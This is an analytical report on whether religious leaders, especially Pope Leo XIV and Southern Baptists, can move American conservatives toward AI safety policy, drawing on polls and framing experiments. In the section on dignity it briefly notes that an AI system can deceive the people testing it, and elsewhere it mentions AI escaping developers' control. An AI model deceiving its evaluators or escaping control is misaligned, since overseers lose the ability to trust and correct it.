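Some preachers connect AI with the end of the world, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2026. They can draw on the Book of Revelation, which describes a beast that rules the nations, an image of the beast that can speak, and a mark without which nobody can buy or sell. Earlier generations of preachers saw the mark in barcodes and credit cards. AI fits the prophecy better than either, since it can talk, persuade and help a government keep track of everyone. Jones uses this imagery when he predicts that future systems will deceive people in ways less like the golden calf and "more like the figures of apocalyptic prophecy".

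Whether such preaching leads people to act depends on how they understand prophecy. A believer who thinks the events in Revelation are fixed may conclude that no law can prevent them and that time is better spent saving souls. One who takes the prophecy as a warning has strong reason to resist the beast's tools, and might refuse a digital identity card or campaign against surveillance.

There is some evidence for resignation on another issue. In a 2013 article, the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support policies against global warming. They reasoned that people who expect the world to end fairly soon see little point in paying now for benefits that will arrive much later. This reasoning may apply less to AI, because safety advocates expect the danger within years. Believers who doubt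 the world will last another century could still want to protect their children for the next decade.

Official Southern Baptist teaching is calmer. The Pathway (2023) reports that the 2023 delegates wanted to approach AI from "a place of eschatological hope", meaning confidence about how God will bring history to its end. The Brentwood group wrote that God is in control of AI's development, so that "nothing will be created that surprises Him". Taken alone, that sentence might persuade a worried pastor that he has nothing to do. The group clearly did not intend this, because it also holds people responsible before God for how they use AI. Christians have long believed that God governs the world and that they should still do practical good, such as building hospitals. But the duties in the Brentwood Statement all concern ministry, so a pastor would find reassurance in it but no guidance on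 what to ask of Congress.

End-times beliefs can also turn people against regulation. Many evangelicals expect the Antichrist to rule through a world government, and an international AI authority could look like the start of one. The investor Peter Thiel made a version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, suggesting that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about existential risk. Advocates who encourage apocalyptic preaching to build support for a treaty may well increase opposition to it.

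### What the YouGov statements measured

YouGov's poll for *The Economist* at the end of May 2026, just after the encyclical came out, may be weaker evidence of which of these messages works best than it first appears. YouGov asked 1,604 respondents whether they agreed with five statements about AI. The statements were lightly edited remarks by Leo XIV and leading figures in the AI debate, and YouGov did not tell respondents whose words they were.

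| Statement, in brief | Adapted from | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feels no joy or pain and does not know from within what love or friendship means | Leo XIV | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% | 21% | 15% |
| People can embrace AI if they do not abandon their capacity for relationship and love | Leo XIV | 61% | 22% | 17% |
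| AI will change jobs as earlier tools did and let people do more | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% | 30% | 15% |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on earth will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | 22% | 50% | 28% |

The pope's and Yudkowsky's statements make very different claims, so the nearly fourfold gap in support doesn't show how much more persuasive the pope's way of talking about AI is. The most popular statement describes what AI is like today, and most of the 59% of respondents who strongly agreed with it had presumably never thought otherwise. The least popular predicts a universal catastrophe with certainty. Someone who put the chance of human extinction at one in three would be terrified of superintelligence but should still disagree with Yudkowsky's sentence. A milder statement about keeping AI under human control would have done much better, judging by the eight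 in ten adults who told AP-NORC in September that this should be a high priority for government.

Leo's statement about embracing AI, by contrast, has the advantage that its condition is easy to accept. An enthusiast can endorse the first half of the statement and a sceptic the second, without either accepting any limit on what companies build.

YouGov asked each question only once, so its poll also can't show whether an argument changed anyone's mind. To find out which argument persuades people, researchers would have to give one group the argument from dignity and another the argument from extinction, both in favour of the same law, and compare each group's support for the law with that of a third group that read neither. The poll included no such comparison and no question about a law to limit superintelligence.

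YouGov found that people with favourable and unfavourable views of the pope agreed with his statements at similar rates. The pollsters inferred that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy, which seems fair. But respondents did not know the statements were his, so their answers cannot show how they would have responded if they had known.

Better evidence about moral framing comes from research on other subjects. In a 2013 paper, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer compared arguments for environmental protection. Liberals were more concerned about the environment than conservatives, but an argument about purity, which emphasised filth and contamination, largely closed the gap without requiring conservatives to adopt liberal values. Warnings about idolatry or the blurring of people and machines appeal to a similar sense that some things are sacred. The parallel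 is promising, but data centres probably don't disgust people the way dirty water does, and it is easier to win agreement right after people read an article than to keep it once a president has argued the other side.

### Does talk of dignity lead to limits?

Safety advocates have reason to worry that weekly sermons on what machines cannot feel could leave congregations seeing little to fear from AI. Religionprof treats a rogue AI as one that becomes sentient and rebels, but a system can deceive the people testing it without feeling anything. Listeners may already be inclined to underestimate AI. In the YouGov poll, 43% said it currently thinks and reasons worse than people do, while 17% said better.

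The best reply comes from the doctrine itself. Believers who base human worth on God's choice do not need to belittle AI, and the evangelicals of 2019 predicted that it would far surpass many human abilities. AI's lack of feeling can even be a reason for alarm, since nobody can appeal to the conscience of something that has none. In YouGov's poll, 7% of respondents trusted AI to make ethical decisions and 75% did not. It is easy to conclude from this that such a system should not have power over people. Religious leaders readily draw that conclusion when they discuss soldiers and judges, but less often when they discuss the models companies are training now.

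People who agree about human dignity can still disagree about AI policy. Someone who believes that God made every person in his image may want a pause on superintelligence, or may want companies to move faster because AI could cure a sick child who also bears that image. Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, argues for a "pro-human worldview" that would direct AI towards human flourishing, a goal very few AI executives would object to.

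Defenders of the approach can reply that political agreement usually starts from a shared principle. The Joint Statement from Rome combined an appeal to dignity with a red line on superintelligence, and Moore backed a prohibition after writing his letter to Trump. But these leaders had chosen to spend time on AI, and some had worked with safety campaigners. An ordinary churchgoer who hears one sermon on the image of God lacks that preparation and may think of his daughter's phone rather than advanced AI. A preacher who also wants him to support limits on superintelligence will have to argue for them separately, and the duty to answer for what one builds is probably a better starting point than the machine's inability to love.

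## Do religious messages and endorsements change political opinions?

Religious messages and endorsements usually don't change political opinions much. In experiments so far, a religious argument for a policy, or news that a religious leader supports it, has moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on average, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. But results vary a good deal from case to case, so a pastor who speaks about AI might have a much larger effect, or might turn people against the message.

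### Three comparisons from 43 studies

Those figures come from *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026), a reanalysis of 43 studies from 26 papers. The two political scientists tracked down the original data, which gave them 58 pairings of a treatment (what people read or heard) with an outcome (the opinion it targeted). The data also let them include previously unpublished results, which account for 38 of the 124 estimates they used (counting comparisons between groups of respondents).

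Every outcome is rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On a yes-or-no question, a 1-point effect means that one more person in a hundred says yes. On a question with five possible answers, neighboring answers are 25 points apart, so a 1-point effect could mean that four people in a hundred move one step.

Sarkar and Coppock measured the full effect of a religious message by comparing people who received one with people who received nothing or something irrelevant, such as a weather report. They tested whether the religion in the message matters by comparing religious messages with secular ones that made much the same point, such as an appeal for charity based on common humanity instead of the Bible. For endorsements, they compared people who learned that a religious leader backed a position with people who read about the position without a religious backer.

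| Comparison | Estimates | Average effect | Standard error | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message | 36 | 1.1 points | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Religious message against similar secular message | 14 | 0.9 points | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Religious endorsement against none | 8 | 1.0 points | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Rounded to whole numbers, all three averages are 1 point with a standard error of 1, which the researchers call an unlikely coincidence. The standard error measures how far an average might differ from its true value by chance alone. The true value is usually within two standard errors of the average, so the true average for endorsements could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +4 points.

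Most of the individual results are just as inconclusive. Of the 36 estimates that compare a religious message with no message, 27 are not statistically significant, eight are significantly positive and one is significantly negative. The estimates range from −14 to +31 points, but the highest ones are very imprecise. One estimate of 28 points, for example, has a standard error of 12. The last column of the table is a better guide to how much results vary, because it leaves out the variation expected from chance.

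Some religious messages seem to have worked well. A Hindu message against sectarianism in India moved opinion by 11 points, and a religious appeal in Nigeria to forgive former Boko Haram fighters moved it by 10. Sarkar and Coppock looked for a pattern that would explain the successes but say they do not have one. The papers' abstracts give a more favorable picture, with the original researchers claiming a positive effect in 64% of them.

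The comparison with secular messages is the most relevant to the case for religious messengers. In these studies, religious language added about a point more than secular language, and none of the 14 estimates stayed significant once Sarkar and Coppock corrected for the number of tests. Replacing "AI could escape human control" with "God gave humanity dominion over the earth" would therefore probably do little on its own.

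But none of these studies compared a religious speaker with one the audience already distrusted. If an institute's ties to effective altruism turn conservatives against its message, a pastor could be far more persuasive than the institute even if his message works barely better than no message at all.

### Do believers respond more?

Sarkar and Coppock found almost no sign that a Baptist, for example, responds more to a Baptist leader than an atheist does, though many scholars have said this would happen. They found significant differences in two of 22 comparisons between people who belonged to the religion in question and people who did not, and in one of 44 comparisons between more and less religious believers. Chance alone would produce about that many.

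Endorsements moved the more religious believers about 3 points less than the less religious ones, although this too could be chance. Only five of the endorsement studies allow a comparison between members of a religion and outsiders, so the evidence is thin and can't rule out that members respond a few points more. Still, it counts against the idea that religious leaders have special influence over their own followers on political questions.

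Political scientists have two explanations for why endorsements work. The first is that people copy the groups they identify with, so a Southern Baptist resolution should mainly move Southern Baptists. The second is that people use an endorsement to guess what a policy is like. For example, a conservative who never goes to church might learn that Southern Baptists support an AI bill and conclude that it is not a left-wing project. Sarkar and Coppock say that none of their studies can separate the two explanations, but the lack of a gap in effects between members and outsiders fits the second somewhat better. If the second is right, that would be good news for safety advocates, because most Republicans do not attend church regularly.

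### What 1 point means for a campaign

An average conceals what any one campaign can expect. Suppose that the true effect of an endorsement depends on the leader, the policy and the audience, and that across all such combinations the effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3. About 95% of the effects then lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean:

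1 − (1.96 × 3) ≈ −5 and 1 + (1.96 × 3) ≈ +7

So nearly all endorsements would have a true effect between −5 and +7 points. About 37% would reduce support for the policy, and about 9% would raise it by more than 5 points. The −5 to +7 range is too narrow, though, because the mean and standard deviation come from only eight estimates. The standard correction widens it to roughly −7 to +9.

A campaign that recruits one pastor to back one bill could see an effect anywhere in that range. A gain of seven points or a loss of five could decide a close ballot measure. A campaign that works with many leaders on many bills should expect an effect near the average, which may still be worthwhile if the endorsements are cheap.

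It makes sense to test a message before spending much on it, but detecting a small effect takes a large sample. If answers vary as much as they did in these studies, a survey needs about 1,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect and about 25,000 to detect a 1-point effect, so a test on a few hundred churchgoers would mostly measure noise.

The eight endorsement estimates are also about subjects very different from AI. Six come from the United States and cover masks, Covid testing, refugees, global warming and same-sex marriage. The other two concern women in politics in Jordan and religious extremism in Burkina Faso.

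The experiment on masks is probably the most useful for AI, because it tested a conservative leader on an issue that had divided the parties. The political scientist Claire Adida and her colleagues told 1,130 American evangelicals that the government recommended masks against Covid-19. Some also read that the evangelist Franklin Graham, a prominent supporter of President Trump, agreed and had called masks "a huge help". All participants then rated the importance of masks from 1 to 10. In their appendix, Sarkar and Coppock estimate the effect of Graham's support at 3.2 points out of 100, or about 0.3 of a step on that scale. The effect was 2.0 points among regular churchgoers and 5.3 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A trusted conservative can apparently shift evangelicals' views on a partisan issue slightly, but rating masks as important is easier than supporting a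 law that requires them.

### The climate encyclical

The closest precedent for *Magnifica Humanitas* is *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical on the environment that Pope Francis released on 18 June 2015. Francis, too, asked governments to act on a danger that scientists had identified. American Catholics were already divided by party before the release, when 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that people were causing climate change.

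Some experts expected the pope to narrow that gap. CleanTechnica's *Many US Catholic Politicians Out Of Touch On Climate Change* (2015) reported that Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate at Yale, predicted from earlier polls that even conservative Catholic Republicans would lend the pope "receptive ears".

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) studied responses to Pope Francis's climate encyclical in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* They interviewed 1,381 people by telephone in the week before its release and 1,374 in the two weeks after it, including 711 extra Catholics so that they could study Catholics separately. After the release, 29% said they had heard of the encyclical. As a group, they were no more concerned about climate change than other people. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it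 were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics followed the same pattern.

The researchers also asked how credible Francis was when he spoke about a moral duty to address climate change. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical rated him less credible than those who did not, while liberal Catholics who knew about it rated him more credible. Li and colleagues describe conservative Catholics as "cross-pressured" between their church and their political allies, and conclude that political identity and group norms "override their deference to religious authority" on climate change.

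The survey supports only part of that conclusion. It did not randomly assign people to hear about the encyclical, and those with the firmest views on climate may simply have followed the news more closely. To address this, the researchers examined 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the release. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change. But people again adjusted their view of Francis's credibility to suit their politics, and conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to mark him down.

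The evidence that conservatives thought less of Francis as a guide on climate is therefore stronger than the evidence that he made them more sceptical about it. The effects in the main survey were small, and 175 people are too few to detect small changes in opinion. In a second study of the encyclical, summarised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, researchers also concluded that whether people accepted the pope's message depended on how credible they found him, and that conservative ideology undermined his credibility while liberal ideology strengthened it.

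Opinion may have shifted a little over a longer period. Edward Maibach and colleagues compared surveys from March and October 2015, before and after the pope's visit to the United States. In October, slightly more Americans said that climate change was happening and that it worried them, and Catholics changed more than others. The share who blamed human activity did not change. Because there was no comparison group, the researchers could not separate the pope's influence from that of other events in those seven months.

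The response was weak partly because Republican politicians had replied before most people heard the message. Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, said he did not take economic policy from the pope. Rick Santorum, another Catholic candidate, said the Church should leave science to scientists. Both men still respected Francis as a religious leader but denied that climate was a religious question, and ordinary conservative Catholics could do the same.

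The Church did little to compete with them. In a survey that July, 40% of American Catholics knew about the encyclical, and 23% of those, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. The others who knew about it must have learned of it elsewhere, often from news coverage that presented it as a political dispute.

American conservatives had opposed climate policy for years before Francis wrote. They have had much less time to form a party line on AI, and in mid-2025 Republicans were as worried about it as Democrats. An encyclical on AI may therefore meet less resistance than *Laudato Si'* did. But any politician who dislikes what a pope or pastor says about technology can give Bush's reply, and President Trump has already given Republicans a reason to do so by calling the danger a hoax.

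### Does the pope's name make a difference?

An experiment avoids the problem of who happens to hear about an encyclical by randomly assigning who sees the pope's name. In a study published in 2022, the political scientist David Buckley showed American Catholics a message on climate change, attributed to Francis for some and to unnamed environmental elites for others. The pope's name made people more inclined to see climate change as a moral issue, but overall it had no significant effect on their beliefs about what causes climate change or their support for government action.

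But it raised both among Catholics who approved of Francis. Sarkar and Coppock could not obtain Buckley's data, so his study is not among their 43, but they judged his results consistent with theirs.

Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues found a similar split between morals and action in a 2017 experiment on a national sample of Americans. A brief reminder of the pope's message made people, especially Republicans, see climate change as more of a moral issue. But it made only Democrats feel more personally responsible for causing climate change or helping to limit it.

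Italian researchers ran a larger test on a different subject. Pope Francis had suggested a universal basic wage in a letter at Easter 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. Between 17 April and 15 May, the researchers asked 4,601 Italians whether they favoured a universal basic income for every worker. They told 2,254 of them that Pope Francis had proposed it and 2,347 that "some people" had. Of those who saw the pope's name, 26.0% were strongly in favour, compared with 20.9% of the others. The average rose by 0.09 on the four-step scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", which is equivalent to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

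That average combines opposite reactions. Francis's name raised support by 0.21 on the same scale, or 7 points out of 100, among people who trusted him most. It lowered support by 0.17, or about 6 points, among those who did not trust him at all. It raised support on the left but made no difference on the right. Practising Catholics did not respond significantly more than people with no religion.

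The researchers asked about trust after the experiment, so the experiment might have partly influenced the answers, although trust was about the same in both groups. Newspapers had covered the pope's letter, so some participants in the "some people" group may have known whose idea it was. That would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

In both the American and the Italian experiments, people's opinion of the pope mattered more than whether they were Catholic. This is a problem for a strategy that relies on clergy to persuade people across party lines. Many Italians on the right distrusted Francis, so his support for a basic income persuaded mostly people on the left, who were already the most likely to favour it. For AI, Pope Leo's standing with American conservatives therefore matters more than how many of them are Catholic. Similarly, a Southern Baptist leader could be a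 poor messenger to other Baptists if they thought he had become liberal.

An endorsement can also backfire among religious people. In another Italian experiment, a moral message from *Laudato Si'* did not substantially change people's willingness to sign a petition for a tax on meat overall, but it reduced willingness among highly religious people.

Another problem is that these experiments compare Francis with nobody in particular. He was a pope, a celebrity and a public figure with known political sympathies, and any of these might explain the results. *Conjoint draft*, a plan for a different experiment on religious and political leaders, makes the same point about real quotations. It proposes varying a speaker's role and religion separately to tell which one people respond to.

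Religious arguments have sometimes moved Republicans even without an endorsement from a well-known figure. In *Jesus was a Refugee* (DeMora, 2024), an appeal to religious values increased support for refugees among white evangelical Republicans. The experiment took place during Trump's first term, when bitter partisan argument over refugees should have made those opinions especially hard to change. This is one of the most encouraging results for anyone who wants to reach the religious right. But the Bible has many passages about strangers and exiles, and none that a preacher could cite as directly in support of limits on superintelligence.

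### Preaching, priorities and political cover

Defenders of religious outreach can fairly object that these experiments test the wrong thing. Participants typically read a paragraph or hear a short recording and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas a churchgoer may listen to the same pastor for twenty years and talk about the sermon with friends who heard it too.

Sarkar and Coppock found that messages resembling real religious communication worked better than short, artificial ones, by 3.4 points. They put little faith in this result because they came up with the explanation after seeing the data. They also mention an experiment in which a religious endorsement raised charitable donations by 38 points, far more than any endorsement has moved a political opinion. People may donate more when a cleric asks them to, without changing their minds about what the government should do.

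Longer exposure to an argument about AI might also work better. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The event combined a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from advanced AI was 70% after the event. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

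The study had no control group, and people who choose to spend an evening considering human extinction are not typical. Still, most congregations are more like the newcomers than the experts, and an evening event at a church could give them a similar amount of time to consider the argument.

Survey experiments can also exaggerate a religious leader's influence. Everyone in the treatment group receives the message, usually without a rebuttal, while most people outside the survey never hear it. If an endorsement moves everyone who learns of it by 5 points, and 29% of the public learn of it, as with *Laudato Si'*, public opinion moves by about 1.5 points, before accounting for any politician's reply. Years of preaching would reach regular churchgoers far more reliably, but churchgoers also hear from other people they trust during those years.

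Another possibility is that clergy affect how much people care about an issue more than what they believe about it. Most Republicans already want AI to stay under human control, but a sermon could lead them to rank AI higher among their concerns. The three comparisons in the reanalysis would not detect this, because they measure whether people agree with a position. Buckley's and Schuldt's results partly fit this idea, since the pope made climate change seem more of a moral issue even where he did not change views on policy. It is not yet known whether such a change leads to phone calls and votes.

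Religious leaders might also influence politicians without changing public opinion. A Republican senator who privately favours limits on AI may fear that supporting them will make him look like an ally of effective altruists. Quoting a Southern Baptist resolution would let him defend his vote in terms his voters respect, even if the resolution hasn't changed their minds about AI. Opinion surveys couldn't detect this effect, so the evidence would have to come from legislators' votes and their own accounts of them.

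The climate encyclical gave political cover to any Catholic Republican who wanted to act on climate change, but Bush and Santorum instead explained why the pope's view did not bind them. A religious endorsement provides useful cover only to politicians who already want to act, or who face more pressure to act than to refuse.

### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have attributed a message about AI to a religious leader and measured the effect. Claims that clergy can or cannot change conservative opinion on AI therefore rely on studies about masks, refugees and climate change.

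The closest evidence is a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, reported in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The survey covered the whole country and six states, five of them Republican. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo's view that AI must be designed for the human good, and with Republican senator Josh Hawley's view that it is a threat, than with investor Marc Andreessen's view that it may be one of the best things people have ever produced.

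As in YouGov's test of Leo's remarks, the statements make different claims, so the result can't separate the speaker from the message.

One online experiment weakly suggests that messengers matter less for AI than advocates hope. Researchers varied both the message about AI's effect on the environment and the person who delivered it. Negative messages raised support for regulation and positive ones lowered it, but whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist made very little difference. A religious leader might have made a larger difference, because neither scientists nor journalists have the kind of tie to an audience that a pastor has.

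No one has tested what happens when a pastor and the president disagree about AI. *When authorities collide* describes a similar experiment on human rights, designed to test whose moral authority counts for more when religious leaders oppose a political leader's position.

For AI, a good experiment would give everyone the same argument for the same bill, such as one that requires a licence to train the most capable models, and change only the speaker: a Southern Baptist leader, the pope, an AI researcher, a group with effective altruist funding, or nobody. With about 500 people for each version, or 2,500 in total, the experiment could probably detect a difference of 5 points between any two versions. With twice as many people, the researchers could also tell half of them that President Trump opposes the bill. They could survey the participants again a few weeks later to find out whether the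 effect had lasted and whether anyone had contacted a member of Congress.

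## Do American conservatives listen to Pope Leo XIV?

American conservatives are less ready to listen to Pope Leo XIV than they were in 2025, probably because he criticised President Trump's war with Iran. Most Catholic Republicans still like him, but Republicans as a whole are split. Prominent conservatives nonetheless received his encyclical on AI fairly warmly. They praised what he wrote about human dignity and war, and objected mainly to the power he wanted to give governments and the United Nations over AI.

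### The dispute over Iran

In April 2026 Trump said that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran's leaders did not open the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours Leo called his words "truly unacceptable". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV is popular with Pa. Democrats after feud with Trump* (2026), Trump wrote days later that the pope was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", and claimed that Leo had become pope only because Trump was president. Leo replied that he was not afraid of the administration. Trump also shared a picture of himself as Jesus healing a sick man. He later deleted it and said it showed him as a doctor.

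Vice President JD Vance, who is Catholic, took Trump's side. He told Fox News that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave public policy to the president. PBS News reports that he soon softened this and said he welcomed Leo's comments even when he disagreed with them.

Trump and Leo also disagree about immigration, so polls taken since April reflect more than one dispute between them. In October 2025 Leo expressed concern about the "inhuman" treatment of immigrants in the United States, according to the Jesuit magazine *America* (2026). On the eve of the country's 250th birthday in July 2026, he praised immigration in a speech streamed to Philadelphia, and he spent the anniversary with migrants in the Mediterranean. In November, *A pope, his bishops, and a rift with Trump* (Schlegelmilch, 2026) still described a rift, which by then included American bishops who oppose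 Trump's deportations.

### What the dispute cost him

The Pew Research Center asked Catholics for their view of Leo before and after the clash. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports that favourable views among Republican and Republican-leaning Catholics fell from 84% in August 2025 to 72% in June 2026, while unfavourable views rose from 6% to 22%. Among Democratic Catholics, the favourable share fell from 89% to 84%. The June survey included 1,848 Catholics, which gives each party's figure a margin of error of about five points. Chance could therefore explain the fall among Democrats, but not the larger fall among Republicans.

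Popes do not usually lose support this early. Francis was as popular with American Catholics a year after his election as he had been at the start. But by the end of his twelve-year papacy, his favourable rating among Republican-leaning Catholics had fallen to 69%. Leo's rating fell most of the way to that level in about a year. Pew interviewed people in the week after the encyclical came out, so a few may have been reacting to it as well as to Iran.

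Catholic Republicans did not simply line up behind the president. In Pew's survey 39% of them said Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, but 32% said Trump had been too critical of Leo, and some said both. Catholics who go to Mass every week also thought better of Leo than those who seldom or never go, by 85% to 73%. That should help him a little on AI, because the Catholics most likely to hear about the encyclical in church are the ones who like him most. (The attendance figures combine both parties.)

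PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, found a similar division in *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*. 67% of Catholic Republicans and 79% of Catholic Democrats view Leo favourably. In 2015, 90% of Catholic Republicans approved of Francis, but *Laudato Si'*, which he published that year, did little to win conservative Catholics over on climate change. A pope can therefore be very popular with Republicans and still fail to persuade them about policy.

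Most Republicans are not Catholic, and non-Catholic Republicans like Leo much less than Catholic ones do. In an early poll reported by Zeale, a Catholic news outlet, 42% of all Republicans viewed him favourably, and most of the rest did not know enough to say. By the time YouGov polled Americans in April 2026, a week into the dispute, many had made up their minds. Republicans who disliked him outnumbered those who liked him by 13 points, although among Catholic Republicans those who liked him led by 15 points. If Catholics make up about a fifth of Republicans, as they do of American adults, non-Catholic Republicans must have disliked him by a margin of about 20 points.

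In the same poll, Leo's net rating was −27 points among Republicans who call themselves MAGA supporters and +14 among other Republicans.

The latest figures by party come from a poll of likely voters in Pennsylvania, conducted by The New York Times, Siena University and The Philadelphia Inquirer on 17–21 August. Republicans were almost evenly divided on Leo, with 40% viewing him favourably and 37% unfavourably. Only 592 people answered the question, so the Republican figures could easily be off by six or seven points. Leo also went to university near Philadelphia, which may make him more popular in Pennsylvania than in most states.

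The table gives the favourable share minus the unfavourable share in each poll.

| Poll | Who answered | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Pew), August 2025 | Catholics | +78 | +87 |
| YouGov, April 2026 | All adults | −13 | +76 |
| Smith (Pew), May–June 2026 | Catholics | +50 | +79 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026 | Likely voters in Pennsylvania | +3 | +68 |

Because the surveys covered different populations, they can't show whether Republicans in general warmed to Leo again over the summer. Democrats like him far more in any case. PRRI found that 67% of the Catholics who view Leo favourably have an unfavourable view of Trump. So at most a third of his Catholic admirers also like Trump, and since about one American adult in five is Catholic, they are no more than 5% of all adults. Anyone who hopes Leo can carry a message about AI to Trump's voters has to rely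 on this small group and on Protestants who respect the pope.

### From Iran to AI

Very few Republicans took the pope's side on the war itself. In YouGov's April poll, 10% agreed more with Leo about Iran and 66% with Trump and Vance. Even Republicans outside the MAGA movement preferred Trump's position. Protestants were more evenly divided, with 39% for Leo and 44% for Trump and Vance, though they include many Democrats.

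Those figures are a poor guide to how Republicans would respond to Leo on AI. Republicans were asked to choose between a pope and their own president during a war. They faced no such choice on AI when the encyclical came out in May. Most already thought the technology was moving too fast, and nearly everyone agreed with Leo's remarks about the limits of machines when YouGov presented them without his name. The administration was also still divided over how far to regulate AI.

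In the April poll, YouGov also showed people three of Leo's remarks about peace, including one that mutual threats do not build stability. More Republicans agreed than disagreed with each remark, but most still sided with Trump on the war. They could likewise accept everything Leo says about human dignity and still back the president if the two men disagreed about a particular AI law.

Such a disagreement has become more likely. In September Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, and in October Leo said the most urgent task was to find international institutions to govern AI. None of these polls asked Republicans to choose between the two men on AI, so it is uncertain how many would follow the pope.

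Religious conservatives do sometimes break with Trump. Among self-described conservatives in the YouGov poll, 67% of those who attend services every week disliked or hated the picture of Trump as Jesus, compared with 48% of those who seldom or never attend. Weekly attenders presumably objected more often because they thought Trump had violated something sacred. Most Republicans did not see the war that way, although Leo considered it a moral question. Their response to Leo on AI may depend on whether they see it as a question about what God made human beings to be, or as another argument about how much the government should regulate business.

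### Conservatives who welcomed the encyclical

Vance became the most senior Republican to praise *Magnifica Humanitas* only weeks after he had told the Vatican to leave policy to the president. *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that he had read only "bits and pieces" but thought it was the sort of thing one would hope for from a leader of the Church. On 28 May he told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that he wanted to "endorse" Leo's concern about AI in war. According to America (2026), he said that people, not machines, must make "decisions over life and death", and asked the graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role in them.

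Vance picked the part of the encyclical that would require the least of companies training commercial models. He may also have interpreted the passage on just war theory, the traditional conditions under which the Church accepts a war as justified, to suit himself. Leo wrote that the theory "is now outdated" because humanity has better means of settling conflicts, such as dialogue and diplomacy. Vance agreed that new weapons make it necessary to "update" the doctrine. But an updated doctrine could permit as many wars as the old one, which is clearly not what Leo wanted.

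Still, Vance's endorsement brought the pope's warning to people who might never have read an encyclical. The conservative Daily Signal covered the speech in *Vance Echoes Pope Leo’s Message on AI in AF Commencement Address* (Cella, 2026), and Focus on the Family's news site, Daily Citizen, covered it in *VP JD Vance*. Evangelicals who learned of Leo's concerns there heard them from a Republican vice president, which may have made them easier to accept than if they had come from Rome.

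The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also welcomed the encyclical. In *AFPI Responds to Pope's Encyclical*, Thayer (2026) wrote that what people "can" do with technology should be moderated by what they "should" do, and that the America First movement shares the Vatican's commitment to AI that serves people. Thayer also hoped that the country would remain the global leader, and credited the administration with having "led the way" in both developing and overseeing AI, a belief that may have made the pope's principles easier to endorse.

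Some evangelicals needed persuading to listen to a pope. In *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning*, Sweeting (2026) told fellow evangelicals that they can be too quick to reject theology from another tradition. He recommended Leo's biblical view of humanity and called the prospect of completely unregulated AI "frightening". He presumably expected some readers to dismiss the encyclical because a pope wrote it.

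Conservative Catholics had fewer doubts about Leo himself, but they had some about his priorities. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo* presents him as a rallying point on AI but complains that he seems to treat unemployment as the biggest threat to families and leaves out efforts to redefine the family. The writer adds that even where he agrees with Leo, the two of them probably have different things in mind. The same is probably true of many conservatives, which helps explain how a text that calls for strict regulation won praise from people who oppose such regulation.

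### Conservatives who objected

Cabinet members responded differently. On the morning after publication, Fox Business asked Interior Secretary Doug Burgum why the pope was commenting on AI. Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for ‘Editorializing’ About AI* quotes his reply that he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope". He then turned to electricity prices and the power stations that data centres need. Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum had dismissed Pope Francis's views on climate change in a similar way in 2015.

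David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and invests in technology companies, praised Leo's emphasis on human dignity. He then asked how people could stop a government with sweeping powers over AI from using them to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He called this "the real alignment problem", borrowing safety researchers' term for making AI do what people intend. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, backed Sacks and compared AI regulation with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies.

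Many conservatives will find Sacks's objection persuasive, since they already distrust both Washington and the technology industry. Leo shares part of the worry, writing that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few", though he was thinking mainly of companies. The objection is strongest against a regulator that decides what chatbots may say about politics. It is weaker against one that tests whether a model can escape its developers' control or help someone build a weapon, because officials could do that without regulating what the model says about politics. Leo asked for political control of AI in general, so the stronger form of the objection applies to his proposal.

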